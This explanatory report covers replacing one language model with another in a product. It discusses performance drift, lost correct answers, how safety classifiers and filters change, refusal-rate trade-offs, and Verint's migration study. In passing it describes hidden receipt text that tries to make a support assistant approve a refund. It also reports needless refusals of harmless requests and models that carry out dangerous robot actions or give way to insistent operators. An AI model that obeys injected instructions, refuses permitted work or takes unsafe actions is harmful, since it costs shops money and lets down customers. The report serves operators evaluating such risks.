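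The style and content of the old model's answers also affect the new model's output. In *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026) had one model write all but the last answer in a conversation and another model write the last. They tested all 72 ordered pairs of nine models on 200 conversations from each of two test sets. They compared each result with the second model's result when it had written the whole conversation itself, which separates the effect of the inherited history from the difference between the models.

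On a test of following instructions that accumulate from turn to turn, the effect of a swap ranged from a loss of 7.6 percentage points, when Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced GPT-5-nano, to a gain of 13.1, when GPT-5-nano replaced Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of that gain may come from Sonnet's better work in the earlier turns, which count toward the score. The effect was statistically significant in 18 of the 72 model pairs on this test and in 16 on a test of questions about a short text, compared with about four expected by chance on each test.

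The text stayed in the prompt for those questions, yet some models still did worse with another model's conversation history. Khraishi and colleagues think the new model sometimes relies on earlier answers instead of rechecking the text. If the primary model wrongly told a customer that her coat was full price, the replacement may rely on that answer even with the order record in its prompt.

A handover can lower the new model's score without making the product worse. DeepSeek-v3.2 had the largest loss on the reading questions when it took over from GPT-5-nano, dropping from 77.4 to 73.0 out of 100. But GPT-5-nano scored only 68.9 on its own, so its users would have been better off after the swap.

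### A swap in the middle of an agent's task

An agent's history is longer, and it includes work already done. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) switched models partway through 500 programming tasks. They always kept the first model's file edits, but gave the second model the full record of the first model's steps in only some runs. The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over seven switching points.

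| Switch | First model alone | Second model alone | Takeover with full record | Takeover with files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.7 | 60.7% | 79.2% | 69.2% | 72.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna to Sol | 58.7% | 83.7% | 67.5% | 79.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 to Haiku 4.5 | 75.8% | 54.6% | 65.6% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol to Luna | 85.8% | 63.6% | 81.0% | 75.4% |

Opus and Sol, the stronger models in their families, recovered less than half of the difference in quality when they took over from a weaker model with its full record. They did better without the record, while the weaker models did better with it. For the Claude pair, discarding Haiku's work and starting again with Opus cost $0.90 per task, compared with $1.61 for continuing from it.

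This suggests that when an agent fails mid-task, the operator should restart the task if the replacement model is stronger, and hand over the full record if it is weaker. But the pattern may not hold for other work. When Ganz and colleagues used tasks in which the user reveals the requirements bit by bit, the stronger Claude model recovered 86% of the difference even with the full record. They also switched only between models in one provider's family, and ran each task once per set-up. Restarting is harmless when the agent has only edited files that someone can restore, but an agent that has already issued a refund might issue it again.

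### Which answers get worse

Operators would save time if they could predict which requests the replacement will get wrong. In August 2026, Sheng and Lu tested such predictions on updates to small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They compared five pairs of successive versions from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families on six public test sets. The last column shows the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model got wrong (negative flips).

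| Test set | Change in average accuracy (points) | Correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | −0.6 to +14.2 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | +1.1 to +7.6 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | +3.1 to +35.6 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | +1.8 to +32.0 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | +1.2 to +18.3 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
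| MBPP (programming) | +2.2 to +15.0 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Average accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 combinations, but in all 30 the new version got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. The highest rates of these losses are partly due to chance. On GPQA, the models did little better than guessing, so the old version got some questions right by luck, and the new version could easily miss them. Larger commercial models probably lose fewer correct answers, as Xu and Wu's lower rates suggest, although those rates are also lower because Xu and Wu counted only reliable declines and divided by all questions.

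Sheng and Lu then tested possible warning signs: the new model's confidence in its answer, the old model's confidence, and several measures of how far the two models' internal calculations differ on the same question. The new model's confidence was the most useful signal on multiple-choice questions, while comparisons between the two models helped more often on harder mathematics and programming.

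Each signal's score is how often it ranks a randomly chosen flip as riskier than a randomly chosen answer that didn't flip, so a coin toss would score 50%. On MMLU-Pro, the new model's confidence scored 82% to 85% among questions that the old model was known to have answered correctly. In live traffic, it isn't known which questions those are, and across all questions the score fell to between 59% and 63%. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions but often little better than a coin toss on school mathematics and programming, so the flips weren't simply the questions that were hard for the old model.

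In a trial of three updates, Sheng and Lu sent the riskiest-looking 10% of requests back to the old model. Using the better signal of risk for each update, they caught 40%, 31% and 29% of the flips, but overall accuracy clearly improved for only one update. They chose the signals after seeing the results, so an operator would probably do worse. In an emergency, there is also no old model to send requests to or compare with, and commercial providers generally don't reveal the internal values that most of these signals depend on.

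An operator who checks only the requests that look likely to go wrong would miss most of the regressions. For a shop, it is still sensible to check refund questions first, because mistakes there cost the most, but good answers about refunds are weak evidence of good answers about delivery or sizes. To estimate how often the replacement fails overall, the shop needs to check a random sample of all its requests.

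### Whether a newer model is a safe substitute

Engineers often assume that a newer or higher-scoring model can replace an older one without much risk, which is reasonable for some products. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.4* says that changing only the model's name is enough when the prompts are short, explicit and limited to a clear task, and the work doesn't depend heavily on research, tools or many steps. It still recommends checking the change with existing tests or a few examples. The GPT-5.5 guide calls for prompt changes where the output must follow a strict format that nothing enforces.

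By those criteria, an assistant that sorts messages into five named categories is a good candidate, while Tursio's tool was a poor one because it relied on unstated rules and strict formats. OpenAI recommended GPT-4.5-preview for general use and said it made up fewer answers than GPT-4o, but on Tursio's prompts it had all of GPT-4.1's problems and several others.

Staying with the same provider helps only sometimes. Khraishi and colleagues found that switching between GPT-5 models had almost no effect on the reading questions. But on the instruction-following test, GPT-5.2 scored 4.5 points lower when continuing from GPT-5-mini's history than from its own, though that difference could be chance.

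An average gain can also hide a serious loss for one customer. Suppose a company runs support assistants for 20 shops with equal traffic, and a new model raises the overall share of correct answers from 80% to 82%. That could happen if 19 shops rose from 80% to about 83% while the twentieth, which sells car parts and gets unusual questions, fell from 80% to 60%, doubling its share of wrong answers.

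Sheng and Lu's results show that the losses can vary widely with the type of work. The update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 raised average accuracy by 3.1 points in school mathematics and 2.1 points in general knowledge. But of the questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model got 2.6% wrong in mathematics and 29.3% wrong in general knowledge.

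## How safety behaviour changes with the model

Models also differ in which requests they refuse and how much harm they do when they control tools. Some of this difference comes from the model itself, and the rest from protective software around it, which may become unavailable along with the primary model.

### What survives a swap

A product can have five layers of protection. The model's training leads it to refuse some requests. The system prompt, the standing instructions the operator sends with every request, adds rules for the product. The provider may run a safety classifier, a separate automated system that inspects requests or outputs and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as dangerous. The cloud platform that rents out the model may also filter text. Finally, the operator can add checks and permissions. For example, the shop's software might hold any refund above $50 until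 an employee approves it, regardless of the model's output.

| Layer | New model, same provider | New provider | Same model, new platform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's training | Changes, often less within a family | Changes | Stays |
| System prompt | Text stays, effect may change | Text stays, effect may change | Stays |
| Provider's classifiers | May change | New provider's, if any | Usually stay |
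| Platform's filters | Stay if they cover the new model | Stay if they cover the new model | New platform's, if any |
| Operator's checks and permissions | Stay | Stay | Stay, unless they run on the old platform |

Safety classifiers can vary a lot between models from the same company. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*, the company sets safeguards separately for each model and type of risk, based on what the model can do. Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions under similar safeguards to Opus 4.8. The newer Opus 5.5 has a stricter classifier for toxicology and other subjects with both beneficial and harmful uses, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains. A chemicals supplier that moved its assistant from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 might find that the assistant no longer answers some questions about toxic products.

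The operator's own prompt can also trigger a classifier. Some prompts tell the model to write its reasoning in one field of the answer before it fills in the reply. Several Claude models may decline such a request as an attempt to extract their reasoning, and Anthropic does not recommend another model for these cases. So a prompt that worked on another company's model could fail on Claude because of that field.

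Classifiers usually move with the model to other platforms. Microsoft confirms that Fable 5's classifiers also run on Foundry, its platform for renting models. But platforms can run different versions for a while. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the company updated Fable's biology classifier on its own apps and API first, on 6 August 2026, and the Amazon, Google and Microsoft platforms were to follow.

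A model swap can easily remove a platform's safety filters. By default, Microsoft filters hateful, violent, sexual and self-harm content of medium severity or above, in both requests and answers, and checks requests for attempts to bypass the model's rules. But as of May 2026, Microsoft's Foundry platform had no built-in content filtering for Claude models, and Microsoft advised customers to set up their own. A shop whose assistant fell back from a GPT model to Claude would have lost the default filters even if it stayed on Foundry. On the Gemini API, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later, according to Google's *Safety settings*, though Google always blocks some content, such as material that endangers children.

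Providers also report blocked requests differently. Gemini returns an HTTP 400 error. When Claude's classifiers block a request, the API returns the success code 200, and the answer is empty if the block comes before any output. When the Claude model itself declines, it writes an ordinary text reply, as Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* notes. If the shop moves from Gemini to Claude, blocked requests therefore disappear from its error rate, and customers may see blank messages.

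A model swap affects the operator's own layer least because that layer doesn't depend on the model. The $50 limit works the same way after any swap. A text filter can also be independent of the model. Operators can configure the filter described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* and apply it to models hosted elsewhere, including OpenAI's and Google's. But if the shop is swapping models because AWS is down, this filter may be down too.

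Changing only the company that runs a model is safer than changing the model itself, but it can still affect the model's behaviour. Some models have many parts called experts and use only a few of them for each token, and a host can save computing power by using fewer. *SafeStart* (2026) tested a model that normally uses eight. One automated grader classed 1.3% of its answers to harmful requests as harmful with eight or six experts, 2.5% with four and 31.6% with two. However, a second grader found a rise of only 1.5 percentage points with two experts, and 67 of the 147 answers that newly counted as harmful were degenerate text. The result is a reason to ask a new host how it runs the model, but it is weak evidence that the model became much more dangerous.

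### Why the refusal rate is a poor guide

For a quick safety check, an operator might compare how often the two models refuse. Suppose the shop gets 1,000 requests, 40 of them harmful.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmful requests (out of 40) | 38 | 25 |
| Refusals of harmless requests (out of 960) | 12 | 25 |
| All refusals | 50 (5%) | 50 (5%) |
| Harmful requests answered | 2 | 15 |

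Both models refuse 5% of requests, so a chart of the refusal rate would show no change. But the new model answers 15 harmful requests instead of 2 and turns away about twice as many customers with harmless requests. The shop can see this only if someone has labelled which requests are harmful.

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) reports almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing harmless requests and complying with harmful ones across 21 open-weight models. On one test set, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.3% of harmful ones. For DeepSeek-R1-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 29.7%. An operator who switched from Llama to DeepSeek would get fewer complaints about needless refusals and might take that as an improvement.

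Airavata, an Indian model, did badly on both measures, at 40.7% and 11.7%, while Qwen-2.5-7B was below 1% on both. So an operator doesn't have to accept needless refusals to get safety. The exact rates matter less than the lack of a relationship between the two measures, because these models are small and fairly old, and the two automated graders often disagreed about which answers were harmful. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found a similar lack of correlation across 72 models, including recent commercial ones.

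A model can also avoid harm without refusing, for example by suggesting a safe alternative. In *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026), GPT-6 Luna explicitly refused only 46% of harmful requests, but 2.7% of the requests got harmful help. *AURA-Eval* (2026), a test of agents, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar refusal rates but different safety rates, because they behaved differently when they didn't refuse.

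Choosing a replacement from the same family somewhat reduces the risk of a large change. Al Hasan and Biswas found that refusal and compliance varied less within families than between them, though they had too few generations of each family for the difference to be statistically significant. But models in the same family can still differ widely. In the test of robotic health attendants, models rarely refused harmless instructions overall, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 25.9%, more than other Claude models.

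### What a system prompt can fix

After a swap, the operator can still edit the system prompt. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (November 2026), Gupta and Tanwisuth measured how much this helps. They wrote 72 system prompts in eight families, each with a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests or asking for clarification. Each family had three levels of clarity, with three wordings at each level. A vague prompt might only tell the model to put safety first, an explicit one stated when to refuse, and the clearest also gave a default for doubtful cases.

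Gupta and Tanwisuth ran these prompts on 13 models with the same sets of harmful and harmless requests. They then used signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate two reasons a model might refuse more. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or more inclined to refuse any request.

Let H be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z converts each share into a position on a normal curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The two measures are:

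- d′ = z(H) − z(F), the ability to tell the two kinds of request apart. Higher is better.
- c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], the reluctance to refuse. A lower value means the model refuses more readily.

The system prompt mostly changed c, the threshold for refusing. The average c was 0.55 with prompts that told the model to answer directly and 0.30 with prompts that told it to refuse unsafe requests, and it fell in all 13 models. For a model with a roughly average d′ (the ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones) of 2.4, this change raises refusals of harmful requests from roughly 74% to 82%, and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also made models more likely to refuse, but had no reliable effect on d′, which stayed between 2.35 and 2.41.

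The choice of model mattered far more than the prompt family or clarity. After allowing for the other factors, it accounted for 91% of the variation in d′, compared with 8% for the prompt family and about 1% for clarity. It also accounted for 94% of the variation in c, compared with 29% for the prompt family. These percentages needn't add up to 100 because each has its own denominator.

So an instruction to be stricter, reused with a new model, will probably shift its behaviour in the same direction as the old model's, but from a different starting point. If the shop wrote "refuse when in doubt" because its primary model was too permissive, a replacement that is already cautious may refuse ordinary customers' requests. The shop can correct this by softening the instruction.

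A model that confuses harmful and harmless requests is much harder to correct. In the example of 1,000 requests, d′ falls from about 3.9 to 2.3. If the shop makes the prompt stricter until the new model again refuses 38 of the 40 harmful requests, and d′ stays at 2.3, the model will also refuse about 260 of the 960 harmless ones.

Gupta and Tanwisuth tested the ten open-weight models on 850 requests but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on only 28 to 30, so the evidence for these three is weaker. The set of 28 contained eight harmful requests, so one answer changes H by more than 12 percentage points, and the study can't show which of the three is safest. Each prompt also had only one priority, whereas a real product's prompt combines many rules. Still, the prompt affected c more than d′ in every subset they checked.

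### Hidden instructions and unsafe actions

A customer could attach a receipt with hidden text telling the assistant to approve a refund. A safe model treats that text as part of the document rather than obeying it. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested prompts that told models to do this, and the share of responses that visibly separated the document's content from instructions rose from 0.23% to 0.96%. The grader saw only the response, so it didn't count models that silently ignored the hidden text, and the other 99% of responses may include such cases. The study therefore doesn't show how well a replacement would resist the hidden text, and the $50 limit is a more dependable protection than a sentence in the prompt.

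The evidence on unsafe actions is better. Alt (2026), in *SayDo*, gave six models the same eleven tasks, each with an innocent instruction and a danger in the surroundings. In one, the operator asks the robot to move a knife, but the only free place to put it is a child's toy box. Alt ran each task in six settings, ranging from a chat question about an imagined robot to control of a simulated robot arm.

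DeepSeek V4.1 Flash chose or carried out the dangerous action in 2% of cases in chat and in 80% when it controlled the arm. The rate rose from 12% to 80% for Kimi K3 and from 42% to 90% for Qwen3.8-27B. The two GPT models stayed at or below 10% in every setting, and Claude Fable 5.2 stayed between 11% and 31% with no clear trend. DeepSeek was as safe as the GPT models in chat, so an operator who tested replacements only that way could have chosen it with confidence.

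In 73% of the unsafe cases, the models flagged the danger before going ahead. They gave way to an insistent operator about twice as often when controlling a robot as in chat. For DeepSeek and Kimi, the largest increase among the single-answer settings came when they had to answer with commands instead of prose. Results from eleven simulated tasks can't show how often a support assistant would issue a wrong refund, but they are a good reason to test a replacement with the tools it will use.

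Safety also depends on the software around the model. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* compared models on their own with the same models inside research agents. With DrugAgent, the success rate of harmful requests rose by 70 percentage points in one comparison, while accuracy on a science test fell by 34 points. An operator who replaces a failed model with another company's ready-made agent also changes this software, so the safety record of the model alone may not apply.

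### When a less capable model is safer

A swap can also make a product safer. When a classifier flags a biology request to Anthropic's Fable 5 as risky, a fallback can send the request to Opus 5, which knows less about dangerous biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some complex biological tasks and could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, while Opus 5 can't help as much even if it answers the same question.

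The risk depends on a model's abilities as well as on which requests it refuses. An operator judging a missing safety layer should therefore also consider what the replacement model can do. Customers whose requests moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 during the June suspension lost Fable's classifiers, but they also lost the abilities those classifiers guarded. A move from Fable 5 to an equally capable model with weaker classifiers would be more worrying.

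The fallback makes Fable 5 less useful for biology. Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked, knowing that this would also affect harmless ones. An update in August 2026 cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's own tests, so that people could get Fable's help with lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5, and Anthropic says Fable isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Anthropic gives no figure for the harm the fallback prevents, or for how many dangerous requests the updated classifier misses, so the case for the fallback rests more on a plausible argument than on measurement.

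This fallback is also far more selective than an emergency swap, in which the operator usually moves everything at once to whatever model is available. The fallback moves only the flagged request and, usually, the rest of that conversation. Anthropic recommends the replacement for each type of risk, and the response identifies the model that answered. A less capable model is not safer in every respect, since a model needs no expert knowledge to obey an instruction hidden in a receipt.

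Operators who use Claude through the API have to turn on the safety fallback themselves, and the automatic version isn't available on Foundry, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. If the fallback model is overloaded, the customer gets the refusal. Only a classifier's decision triggers the fallback, so during an outage the API returns the error, and the operator needs a separate rule for outages.

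## Preparing a replacement before it is needed

Changing the model name takes a minute, but writing test questions and grading the answers can take days. An operator can do that work while the primary model is still running, which is usually the only time to record its answers.

### Uses, risks and test questions

The first step is to list every place where the product uses the model. It is easy to miss one. In 26% of the migrations that Kim studied, programmers had to change the model's name in three or more files. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes an export that can help, which shows a customer's usage by model and by API key (the code that identifies a program to the provider).

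For each use, the operator notes what a bad answer could do. The shop's list might look like this:

| Use of the model | What a bad answer could do | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about returns | Promise money the shop doesn't owe | Tested replacement |
| Issuing refunds | Pay out the wrong amount | Staff approve every refund during a swap |
| Scoring messages as complaints | Leave an angry customer without a reply | Tested replacement with its own threshold |
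| Writing product descriptions | Little, since staff read them first | None, because the work can wait |

The uses that need a tested replacement also need an evaluation set. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, recommends starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, which a team can find in its bug tracker and support queue. That many are enough to detect large changes, but a mature product may need more and harder tasks to detect small ones. Tursio, the database search company, took 110 questions from hundreds of customers' workloads and sorted them into three difficulty levels. According to Tripathi and colleagues, the hardest level includes questions that failed when the engineers previously changed models.

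Past failures alone make a poor test set for a model swap. A negative flip can happen only on a request that the primary model handles correctly, so the shop also needs many ordinary questions that its assistant already answers well. The set should include both sides of each rule, such as returns after 20 days and after 40, because a model that approves every return would pass a test made only of valid ones. To test safety, the set also needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them.

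Each question also needs a clear standard for a correct answer. Anthropic suggests that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an answer, and that the team should keep one answer known to pass. Without these checks, a low score may come from a faulty grader. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on a public test of scientific computing, partly because the grader rejected "96.12" when it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed the test and gave the model less restrictive software, it scored 95%.

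### Recording the baseline

A rented model runs only on the provider's computers, so the shop can't keep using a retired version as a programmer can with an ordinary software library. Once the primary model is retired, or during an outage or suspension, every request fails and the shop can no longer collect its answers. The shop's conversation logs would help a little, but they hold only one answer to each question, often written under an older prompt or returns policy.

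A retired model is sometimes still available on another platform. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku on its own platforms on 20 April 2026. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* listed its shutdown date as 23 August, for existing customers only, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* listed 13 November for three Asia-Pacific regions, so some customers could still record a baseline after Anthropic retired the model. This option doesn't help when a government order covers every platform, as the Fable 5 order did. Anthropic keeps the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of its retired models and hopes to offer the models publicly again, but it has set no date.

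The archive that Xu and Wu released with their comparison of GPT models is a good guide to what to store. It holds the settings of each request, the full answer, the model name that the provider returned, the token counts and the time. The full answer matters most because it can be graded again. Xu and Wu scored the same answers under strict and loose rules without querying any model again. The shop should also keep the returns policy and order records used in each prompt, because the right answer may be different if the policy changes before the swap.

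One answer per question is too few. With 50 attempts per question, Xu and Wu found 202 reliable declines in all. When they drew a single attempt from each model, only 87 of those 202 appeared as changes from right to wrong. Another 88 such changes appeared on questions that had not reliably declined. Few organizations will pay for 50 attempts, but even five would show which questions the primary model answers inconsistently.

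### Keeping candidates ready

The shortlist should cover the ways the shop might lose its primary model. It needs a newer model from the same family in case the primary is retired, and one from another company, preferably on another cloud, in case of an outage or a ban. Providers can retire the candidates too. Anthropic promised to keep Claude Haiku 4.5 until at least 15 October 2026, and since that date it has been able to retire the model with 60 days' notice.

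Each candidate needs its own tested prompt, stored with the request settings, thresholds and any changes to the parser. The shop repeats the tests whenever any of these change, or when the tools, the returns policy or the model version changes. A change can be easy to overlook. For example, Anthropic removed the temperature setting, which controls how much a model's answers vary, from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. If a shop moved to this version, its stored request to an older Claude model could fail, even though the prompt and the model are the same.

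AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems* argues that rarely used fallbacks are dangerous because their faults stay hidden until an emergency. Around 2001, Amazon's website showed shipping speeds from caches, which stored ready answers, and looked them up in the main database if a cache failed. This worked for months. Then all the caches failed at about the same time, and the flood of requests locked up the database, which took down the whole website and Amazon's warehouses worldwide. Without the fallback, customers would have lost only the shipping speeds.

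Amazon therefore avoids fallbacks where it can and uses the rest as often as possible in normal service. The shop could do the same by sending a few low-risk questions to the replacement every day, which would reveal an expired key or a rejected setting. A few questions don't show whether the replacement can handle all the traffic at once. Google Cloud's migration guide includes load tests for this reason. Pandey and Singh's software began mixing up conversations only when many moved at the same time.

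### How Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku

The most detailed account of a company choosing a replacement comes from Verint, which sells customer-service software. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a client's documents to answer questions, mainly for call-centre staff. The system handles an average of 5.3 million chats a month across six regions and ran on Claude 3 Haiku. The model has to return its answer in XML, a text format with labelled tags, and set a flag when it can't answer. Verint prefers "I don't know" to a confident wrong answer, as long as the model doesn't give that response too often.

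Their procedure has six steps:

1. Select models that pass the company's internal checks and cost limits.
2. Drop any that struggle to produce the required format.
3. On each test set, count the "I don't know" answers and compare correctness with the old model's.
4. Drop models that are slower, say "I don't know" significantly more often, or are measurably less correct on any test set.
5. Check the style of the remaining models' answers, improve the prompt if necessary, and test again.
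6. Choose one or more models that together cover every region and type of input, using price and quality to decide between them.

Eleven models passed the first step. Verint then dropped OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models because they didn't produce the XML consistently. Qwen3-32B had a similar problem, which the engineers quickly solved by adding examples of correct XML to the prompt. A similar fix might have worked for the GPT-OSS models too.

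The engineers tested the other nine models on Verint's customer-service questions and on 200 questions from HotpotQA, a public test set. They tried Qwen3-32B with and without its reasoning mode. The table shows the estimated percentage-point change in correct answers compared with Claude 3 Haiku, with 90% intervals.

| Model | Verint's questions | HotpotQA | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +12.8 (6.5 to 19.9) | +8.2 (3.9 to 12.7) | Reached final five |
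| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +9.9 (4.6 to 15.8) | +7.2 (3.0 to 11.7) | Dropped, slower |
| Qwen3-32B | +9.8 (4.2 to 16.2) | +6.4 (2.7 to 10.3) | Chosen as main model |
| Qwen3-235B | +9.1 (4.2 to 14.7) | +5.6 (1.7 to 9.7) | Reached final five |
| Nova Pro | +5.6 (0.7 to 11.2) | +6.8 (2.5 to 11.4) | Reached final five |
| Qwen3-32B with reasoning | +5.6 (0.2 to 11.6) | +5.5 (2.0 to 9.3) | Dropped, worse style |
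| Nova 2 Lite | +4.9 (0.2 to 10.1) | +4.8 (0.7 to 9.0) | Chosen for files |
| Nova Lite | +0.7 (−4.8 to 6.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.8) | Dropped, no clear gain |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.6 (−4.8 to 6.0) | +3.4 (−0.7 to 7.6) | Dropped, no clear gain |
| Nova Micro | −9.3 (−15.9 to −3.6) | −1.3 (−5.6 to 3.0) | Dropped, less correct |

Seven of the ten set-ups clearly beat the old model, Claude 3 Haiku, on both test sets. This is encouraging for anyone who has to leave an old model, but Claude 3 Haiku dates from March 2024, and most of the models tested against it were newer. An operator who loses the newest model in an emergency may have to move to an older one, as when Fable 5's users moved to Opus 4.8.

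Nova Micro was the only model that was clearly worse, and this would have been hard to notice without the comparison. On Verint's questions, it followed the XML format and said "I don't know" exactly as often as Claude 3 Haiku, but its accuracy was about nine points lower.

Casey and colleagues applied a stricter rule than the one they wrote down. Step 4 drops a model that is measurably less correct, but they also dropped Nova Lite and Gemma because they couldn't be confident that either was better. A company with time and several good candidates can be this strict. In an emergency, a model that is probably about as good may be enough, though the intervals for these two models include a loss of almost five points.

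Verint chose Qwen3-32B, although Claude 4.5 Haiku had the best results for correctness. Haiku cost more and was available in only one of the four regions outside the United States that Verint listed. Qwen3-32B was in the cheapest price group, was available in all four and answered in about 0.6 seconds, compared with about 1.1 for the old model. It couldn't process files, so Verint chose Nova 2 Lite for that work.

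The tests covered only English, although the system supports several languages. For the other languages, Verint relied on the breadth of the two models' training and on earlier translation results. Verint's own question set was small. The paper gives its size as 51, though the percentages fit a set of 94. The study ends with the choice of models, so it doesn't show how the new models did with real customers.

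Casey and colleagues also tried to improve the prompt for Nova 2 Lite, with mixed results. Amazon's prompt-optimisation tool produced a version that scored 3.3 points lower on HotpotQA and showed no clear change on Verint's questions. Two prompts from another automatic tool, MIPROv2, gained 6.6 and 8.0 points on Verint's questions but nothing on HotpotQA, even though the tool had used other HotpotQA questions as training examples. Both also made the model answer "I don't know" more often. Two prompts that the engineers rewrote by hand gave no clear gain on either set.

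Verint's old prompt worked well on most of the new models, unlike Tursio's, probably because it already spelled out its rules, while Tursio's relied on the old model to infer them. So a team should run its existing prompt on each candidate first, and rewrite it only where the tests show a problem.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Verint used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to grade the answers. To find out how often this grader was wrong, three people graded a sample by hand without seeing its grades. They sometimes disagreed. For example, when a bank's customer asked how long a response to a cash-machine complaint should take, the system mentioned a provisional refund within ten days but not the 45 days allowed for the investigation. One person marked this answer correct and two marked it incomplete. They eventually agreed that it was correct, and agreed on rules for similar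 cases.

On Verint's own questions, the grader approved 37 of 40 correct answers and 5 of 14 wrong ones. Casey and colleagues adjusted these counts slightly for the small sample, which gave two rates:

- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of correct answers that the grader marks correct. Here it is 0.905.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of wrong answers that the grader marks correct. Here it is 0.375.

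This was the best of the five automated graders they tried. Another, which scored relevance, approved about 81% of the correct answers and about 81% of the wrong ones, so its verdicts did not indicate whether an answer was correct.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how such errors distort a score:

Reported rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

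Suppose the shop's primary model gets 80% of the questions right and the replacement gets 70%. With Verint's grader, the primary model's reported rate is 0.905 × 0.80 + 0.375 × 0.20, or 79.9%, and the replacement's is 0.905 × 0.70 + 0.375 × 0.30, or 74.6%. The ten-point drop looks like about five points because the grader approves more than a third of the additional wrong answers. The primary model's reported rate is almost exactly right only because the grader's two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out when accuracy is near 80%.

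Turning the formula around gives the correction:

True rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the replacement, this is (0.746 − 0.375) / (0.905 − 0.375), or 70%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and first published in 1978. The correction fails when TPR and FPR are equal, because the denominator is then zero. They were nearly equal for the relevance grader.

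The correction's accuracy depends on how accurately the two error rates are estimated. Verint's sample contained only 14 wrong answers, so the 90% interval for the false positive rate runs from 0.19 to 0.58. The reported drop from 79.9% to 74.6% would mean a true loss of about 7 points at the low end of that interval and about 16 at the high end. In an example from Lee and colleagues, an operator needs about 200 hand-graded answers to narrow the interval around the true rate to ten points.

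The method also assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for both models. A replacement that writes more persuasive wrong answers would break this assumption. If the grader approved 55% of its wrong answers instead of 37.5%, the replacement's reported rate would be just under 80%, and the shop would not notice the ten-point loss. The shop should therefore grade some of the replacement's answers by hand, as well as the primary model's.

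In Verint's own correction, Casey and colleagues instead assume that each answer has an even chance of being correct before they consider the grader's verdict, which pulls high scores towards the middle. The grader approved 81.9% of Qwen3-32B's answers to Verint's questions. Verint's method turns this into an estimate of 60.8%, while the formula above gives about 84%. Both methods rank the models in the same order, but Verint's shrinks the gaps between them, so Nova Micro's true loss may be larger than nine points.

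A team that has hand-graded 200 answers may not need an automated grader. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models as graders on a set of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and found that none was accurate enough to be worth correcting. Using the human grades directly would have given a more precise result. The automated grader did better on an easier test set. It also saves time in an emergency, because the team can measure its error rates weeks beforehand and then use it to grade hundreds of new answers within minutes.

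The grader model can also become unavailable. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 in June 2026, two months after Verint's study came out. A team that has kept the full answers and the human grades can measure a new grader's error rates without more hand-grading, then rescore the old baseline. The grader should run on a different provider from the primary model, or one outage may stop both.

### What preparation costs, and when to prepare less

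Mani and Liu (2026), writing for Google Cloud in *Three lessons in accelerating foundation model upgrades*, report that changing models often requires slow and costly testing. Much of that work comes before the first change. Anthropic reports, without giving measurements, that teams with an evaluation set can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026), in *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, report that Descript, which makes video-editing software, built a test from real users' projects that measures quality, cost and speed in under six hours for each model change. Many outages are shorter than six hours, so a team needs the replacement's test results before an outage begins.

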